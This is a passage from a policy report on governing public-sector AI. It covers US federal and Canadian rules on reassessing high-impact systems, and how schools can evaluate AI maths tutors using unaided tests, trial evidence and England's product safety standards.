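An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt. The memorandum creates no rights for members of the public, so a claimant couldn't rely on it in court.

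A chatbot that only answers questions about benefits may fall outside these duties. A claimant who gives up after a wrong answer has made that decision herself, so the agency can argue that it made no decision based on the chatbot's output.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. VA had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA had not finished the monitoring plan or independent review for its one high-impact use. Five departments, including Health and Human Services and Justice, neither replied nor published an update. Almost no agency reported using a waiver.

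Agencies need fewer waivers if they classify fewer uses as high-impact. The government reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that Veterans Affairs classified 59% of its uses as high-impact, while Health and Human Services classified only two of nearly 450 that way. Both departments deal with people's health, so the gap is hard to explain by differences in their work alone.

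Some agencies also reclassified uses around the deadline. The Department of Energy moved Copilot for Microsoft 365 out of the high-impact class at one laboratory. That change may be correct if researchers use it to write emails, but the VA inspectors found staff using a similar product for clinical notes. Agencies therefore need to classify each use separately and check from time to time whether staff have found new uses.

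The budget office lists screening people for federal jobs among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably don't count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Whether a tool only supports the evaluation depends on how often officials depart from its output, which an agency could measure.

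### When the system or the law changes

Under M-25-21, an impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessing the system and procedures for doing so after a "significant modification". The term covers software updates and changes in the conditions or context of use, if they alter the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This is broader than the EU AI Act's "substantial modification", which concerns changes to the system itself.

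Canada's rules apply to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The 2024 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use, and to update it on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the results determine which other requirements apply. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tells departments to verify that a system still complies after a significant modification, which in practice involves a new assessment.

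The two sets of rules would probably treat three changes to a high-impact benefits system as follows:

| Change | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Reassess if earlier evaluations have become misleading | New assessment if the modification is significant |
| A tool that recommended decisions starts making them | Reassess | New assessment, because the scope has changed |
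| The income limit rises but the software stays the same | Arguably reassess, because the old test results may mislead | Probably nothing until the next scheduled update |

A department can also update an assessment without anyone deciding whether to keep the system. A proposal in the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* would require departments to approve the updated assessment too.

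A department in either country can set its own rule for when to retest, which avoids arguments over whether a new income limit is a "modification". When a provision tied to a test case is due to change, the team re-runs the affected cases before the change takes effect. If the system would wrongly turn someone away, the department stops using it for that benefit until the team has fixed the fault. A new limit would usually need only this retest, but an entirely new benefit would need new cases and a fresh approval.

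## Education: when the failure shows only later

A teacher can check an AI mathematics tutor's explanation as soon as it appears, just as a lawyer can check a benefits assistant's answer. But the tutor's job is to leave pupils able to solve the next problem alone, and nobody can tell from the conversation whether they can. Pupils may like the tutor, finish more exercises and get more of them right, yet learn less than they would have without it, and this shows only when they stop using it.

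Exercises completed and pupils' ratings are proxy measures. They are easy to record, and people use them instead of measuring learning itself, which is harder or slower.

### Practice scores and exam scores in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that compared the practice scores of nearly 1,000 secondary pupils with their later exam scores. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish school in autumn 2023 and included four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints that teachers had helped to design. Both tools used GPT-4. A control group had no AI.

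During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, which pupils took without the tools, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than the control group's. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

The practice scores correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but wrongly ranked GPT Base above no AI. GPT Tutor's 127% gain in practice also disappeared when pupils worked alone, so a school that bought it for that gain would not have seen pupils do better on their own. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading the result as evidence that the safer version improved unaided learning.

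### When a proxy can stand in for learning

A proxy can stand in for learning if changes to the tutor that raise the proxy also raise what pupils can do without the tutor. A correlation between practice scores and exam results isn't enough to show this, because able pupils usually do well at both, and a tutor can raise practice scores by doing part of the work.

For the same reason, time spent on a product is a poor proxy for learning. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports that Paul Waugh, an English education minister, is worried about products that use game-like features to increase screen time. Very low use is more informative, because pupils can't learn from a tutor they never open. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Stanford evidence review, which cites one platform that 40% to 47% of pupils never used when left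 to work independently.

A short test taken without help, a week or more after the lesson, is a much better proxy for learning than work done with the tutor, because the tutor can't raise the score by supplying answers. The test still can't show what pupils will remember in a year. The school needs to repeat it after a major update to the tutor, since the new version may help pupils in a different way.

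### Do newer trials find the same harm?

A better model won't necessarily help students learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use AI and had GPT-4o already open on their screens. All the students then took a test without help. Those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on average than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On another unaided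 test a week later, the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

The students in this experiment mostly asked the chatbot to explain things, which may be why the result differs from the Turkish one. Among those who used AI, 61% worked with it, 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in better essays than the control group, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better. This fits the crutch explanation, but the evidence is weak. If half of the 211 students were allowed AI, the 9% is only six or seven people, and they chose how to use it.

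None of this shows that a 14-year-old with a homework deadline will ask for explanations. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

### The LearnLM trial

In another trial, qualified teachers checked every message before a pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the British mathematics platform Eedi, reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools in May and June 2025. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 pupils, this was always a pre-written hint. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned either to a teacher who wrote the messages or to LearnLM, a Google model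 trained for teaching, which drafted them for a teacher to approve, edit or replace. Seventeen teachers did the tutoring.

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors outperform hints by 26 points on the second attempt, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit, which the pupil starts without help. Judging tutors by how often pupils correct the mistake in front of them would therefore have greatly exaggerated the tutors' value.

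LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next unit was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. The trial didn't follow pupils to a later exam, and because each pupil could get both kinds of tutor, it couldn't measure the long-term effect of either. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Google has since added LearnLM's teaching abilities to its Gemini models, so a school can't assume the product it uses would do as well.

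### Can approval rates serve as a monitoring signal?

The teachers approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Including drafts with edits of only one or two characters, which usually removed or changed an emoji, raises the figure to 76.4%. An approval rate is tempting to monitor because it requires no extra work from the teachers.

But the approval rate barely reflects factual errors. The trial found five. If there had been 50, and teachers had corrected all the extra ones, the rate would have fallen only from 74.4% to about 73.2%. Most edits were made for other reasons, with 44.3% changing the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, and 19.5% changing the tone. The count of five may also be too low, because it came from a review of the 926 drafts that teachers had changed and would not include errors in drafts they had approved.

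As with clinicians' agreement at Stanford, a rising approval rate may only mean that people are checking less closely. In the trial, 82.4% of tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was helping them support several pupils at once, but someone supervising more conversations has less time to check each draft. A vendor could also raise the rate by making the model stop asking questions sooner. Frustrated pupils might prefer that, but they could also start using the model as a crutch again.

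A fall in the approval rate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a steady or rising rate is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Schools would learn more by recording why teachers edit drafts and having a second teacher read some of the approved ones. In many products, no teacher approves the messages. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that after the British government announced plans for AI tutoring tools, tutors feared the tools would lack human oversight.

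### What to test in a tutor

Unaided tests measure learning, but they won't reveal how a tutor responds to a frightened child. An evaluation also needs test conversations, such as these invented ones:

| Behaviour | What the test pupil does | What a good tutor does |
|---|---|---|
| Giving hints before answers | Demands the answer four times, then types a random number | Offers a smaller step and doesn't treat the number as a real attempt |
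| Correcting false beliefs | Insists that multiplying always makes a number bigger | Asks for half of 8 and helps the pupil see the conflict |
| Suiting the pupil's age | Asks at 11, and again at 16, why two negatives make a positive | Answers correctly both times, with formal algebra only for the older pupil |
| Handling disclosures of harm | Mentions during an exercise that she is afraid to go home | Stops the exercise, directs her to an adult who can help, alerts the school and promises no secrecy |
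| Avoiding emotional dependence | Chats longer each evening for three weeks and says nobody else understands her | Keeps to the work, encourages her to talk to people she knows and flags the pattern |

Testers can't detect emotional dependence with one message, because each evening's conversation may look harmless on its own. A tutor that gives hints before answers also needs a limit on how long it withholds an explanation, since one that never explains fails a pupil who is stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports no known earlier study of whether a tutor with safeguards changes its help when a pupil stays stuck.

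Existing frameworks for rating tutors cover whether a reply identifies the mistake, reveals the answer and gives the pupil something to do next. *EduGuard* (2026) applies a similar test to programming tutors. A tutor based on GPT-4o mini, now an old model, scored 84.2% for correctness but gave the answer away in 22.7% of its replies. A Llama tutor designed to teach by asking questions did so in 25.4%. The intervals for the two rates overlap, so the design brought no visible reduction in leaked answers. An evaluation that graded only correctness would have missed these leaks.

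Teachers should help write these tests, because they know which mistakes pupils make and when struggling stops helping them. Google held workshops with teachers and learners for *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024). A Cambridge report covered in FE News' *Policymakers must give teachers a stronger voice on AI policy in schools* recommends that both groups also help choose and evaluate tools. The reasons for edits in the LearnLM trial would be a good start for a rubric, since the most common reason was pace, which a test of correctness doesn't measure.

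For child safety, the University of Oxford and England's Department for Education are collecting imagined examples of how the Department's standards apply to products, as University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* explains. Child-protection staff could turn such examples into test conversations. (The school AI "benchmarks" in Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) are standards for how teachers use AI, not tests of models.)

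### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards apply mainly to companies that supply schools and colleges. They date from January 2025 and were last updated on 19 January 2026. The update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The manipulation section rules out flattery.

Products for pupils should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. By default, they also shouldn't provide complete worked examples, except in specific cases such as reviewing earlier work. The limit on worked examples could be too strict, because many teachers use one to introduce a new method. To limit emotional dependence, products should not present themselves as people, and they should set time limits and remind pupils that AI can't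 replace human relationships.

Under the monitoring requirements, a product should record prompts and responses, and alert the school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection, to possible disclosures of harm. It should look for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm or a sudden rise in use at night. Teachers should receive regular data on how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them, which the Department for Education calls cognitive offloading.

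Offloading is a better proxy than exercises completed, because it tracks the behaviour that probably harmed learning in Turkey. But a product can count only the offloading that happens inside it. If a stricter tutor leads pupils to use ChatGPT in another browser tab, the reported rate will fall while their learning gets worse. Developers should also publish a plan for monitoring the product's effect on children, with outcome measures and review intervals. They choose the measures themselves, so they don't have to test pupils without the tool.

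The standards are much vaguer about updates. Suppliers should "sufficiently test new versions or models" before release, but the Department sets no minimum number of test cases or pass mark and requires no independent check. A supplier could therefore test a new version on twenty conversations or on thousands and claim to comply either way.

Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected when the expectations were updated that many tools in schools would not yet meet them. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that checks based on documents don't show whether systems are safe in real use, and called for independent audits of their behaviour. The institute audits education technology itself, so it could benefit from such a rule, but its argument is sound.

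In November 2026 the government announced a certification scheme that it will run itself, and joining may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer, according to Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools. If a certificate covered only the version that the government had examined, a supplier's next update would raise the same question.

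### A calendar for one school

Suppose an English secondary school uses a mathematics tutor with 180 pupils in Year 9, aged 13 and 14. It could plan its year like this:

| When | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July | Teachers run 100 saved conversations on the model planned for September and update the cases for any curriculum change | Approve the tutor for the year or not |
| First week of September | Pupils take a test without help; the safeguarding lead receives a trial alert | No use until the alert arrives |
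| Each half-term | Teachers read 50 random conversations | Investigate or carry on |
| January | Pupils take an unaided test on the autumn topics | Continue, limit the tutor to some topics or stop |
| February holiday | Teachers rerun the saved conversations if the model has to change | Switch or stop |
| March to June | No planned changes; urgent safety fixes only, with a retest | Suspend the tutor if a fix fails |
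| Late June | Pupils take an unaided test on the whole year | Renew or end the contract |

An unplanned update or a serious incident should still force a review at any time, like the triggers in the hospital's plan.

Model retirements don't follow the school year. A developer that gives 60 days' notice of a retirement on 1 May will tell its customers in early March, and the replacement will arrive just before the summer exams. The school should therefore ask the vendor in July for the model's earliest possible retirement date. If that date falls in the exam season, the vendor can choose a newer model or plan the switch for February.

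The curriculum changes more slowly. According to ITPro's *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*, the government plans, subject to consultation, to publish a new national curriculum in summer 2027, for teaching from September 2028, and to phase in new GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, from September 2029. Teachers would have about a year to write new test conversations. They would also have to keep the old ones, because in 2028–29 the tutor might need to teach the new curriculum to Year 9 while older pupils still prepared for the old exams. As with the benefits assistant, each case needs to be labelled with the dates and groups it applies to.

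For the January test, the school needs to compare how pupils do with and without the tutor. Three of its six classes could use the tutor for one topic and the other three for the next, so that each pupil learns one topic with it and one without. The margin of error would then be about 0.11 standard deviations, provided that pupils' scores on the two topics have a correlation of 0.7. Giving the tutor to 90 pupils and withholding it from the other 90 would produce a margin of about 0.29, too wide to detect a loss of 0.2 reliably. The true margins are wider in both cases because pupils in a class share a teacher, but several schools could pool their results to narrow them.

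Teachers' own use of AI can confuse the comparison. FutureEd describes a draft study from Turkey, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in 2025. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish trial, thinks teachers may be letting AI produce lesson materials with very little input. If some teachers start making worksheets this way during the autumn, the school should record it, or it may mistake the effects of the worksheets for effects of the tutor.

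### Workload and surveillance

Teachers can reasonably object that all this is more unpaid work. Reading 50 conversations each half-term at five minutes each takes 25 hours a year. Alerts could take far more. If 1,000 pupils use a tutor three times a week and 1% of sessions set off a false alarm, the safeguarding lead gets 30 false alarms a week, which take five hours to check at ten minutes each. Matt Wrack, who leads the teachers' union NASUWT, has already asked how schools will find time for the new curriculum while their legal duties grow.

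The Department asks suppliers to write reports that non-experts can understand and that don't add too much to supervisors' work. Vendors could run the saved conversations and pay teachers to grade them, and schools could share cases. The unaided tests can replace tests that teachers already set. Raising the alert threshold would also save time, but more disclosures would be missed, so the safeguarding lead should make that choice, not the vendor. If the school can't spare 25 hours for checking, it should use the tutor with fewer classes.

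Surveillance is the harder objection, because a product that follows the standards records what children type, how long they stay and whether they seem distressed. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* recommends that teachers also read the logs to assess pupils' thinking. But pupils who know that adults may read what they type may hide their mistakes, or take their worries to a chatbot that doesn't alert anyone.

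The Department wants products to store as little as possible, limit access to authorised staff and report on emotional engagement without revealing what a pupil wrote. The school should also tell pupils, in words they understand, which messages will reach an adult. Privacy would still conflict with monitoring, because a system can detect growing dependence over three weeks only if it keeps some record of those weeks. The system could keep session times and counts of personal disclosures for longer than the full text.

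Teachers also leave a record when they override a pupil's time limit, because the standards call for a written reason. A head teacher could later use those reasons to judge their work. The Department says schools and suppliers shouldn't use monitoring and safeguarding data for any other purpose. A school that wants honest reasons from its teachers should put in writing that this restriction rules out using the data in staff appraisals.
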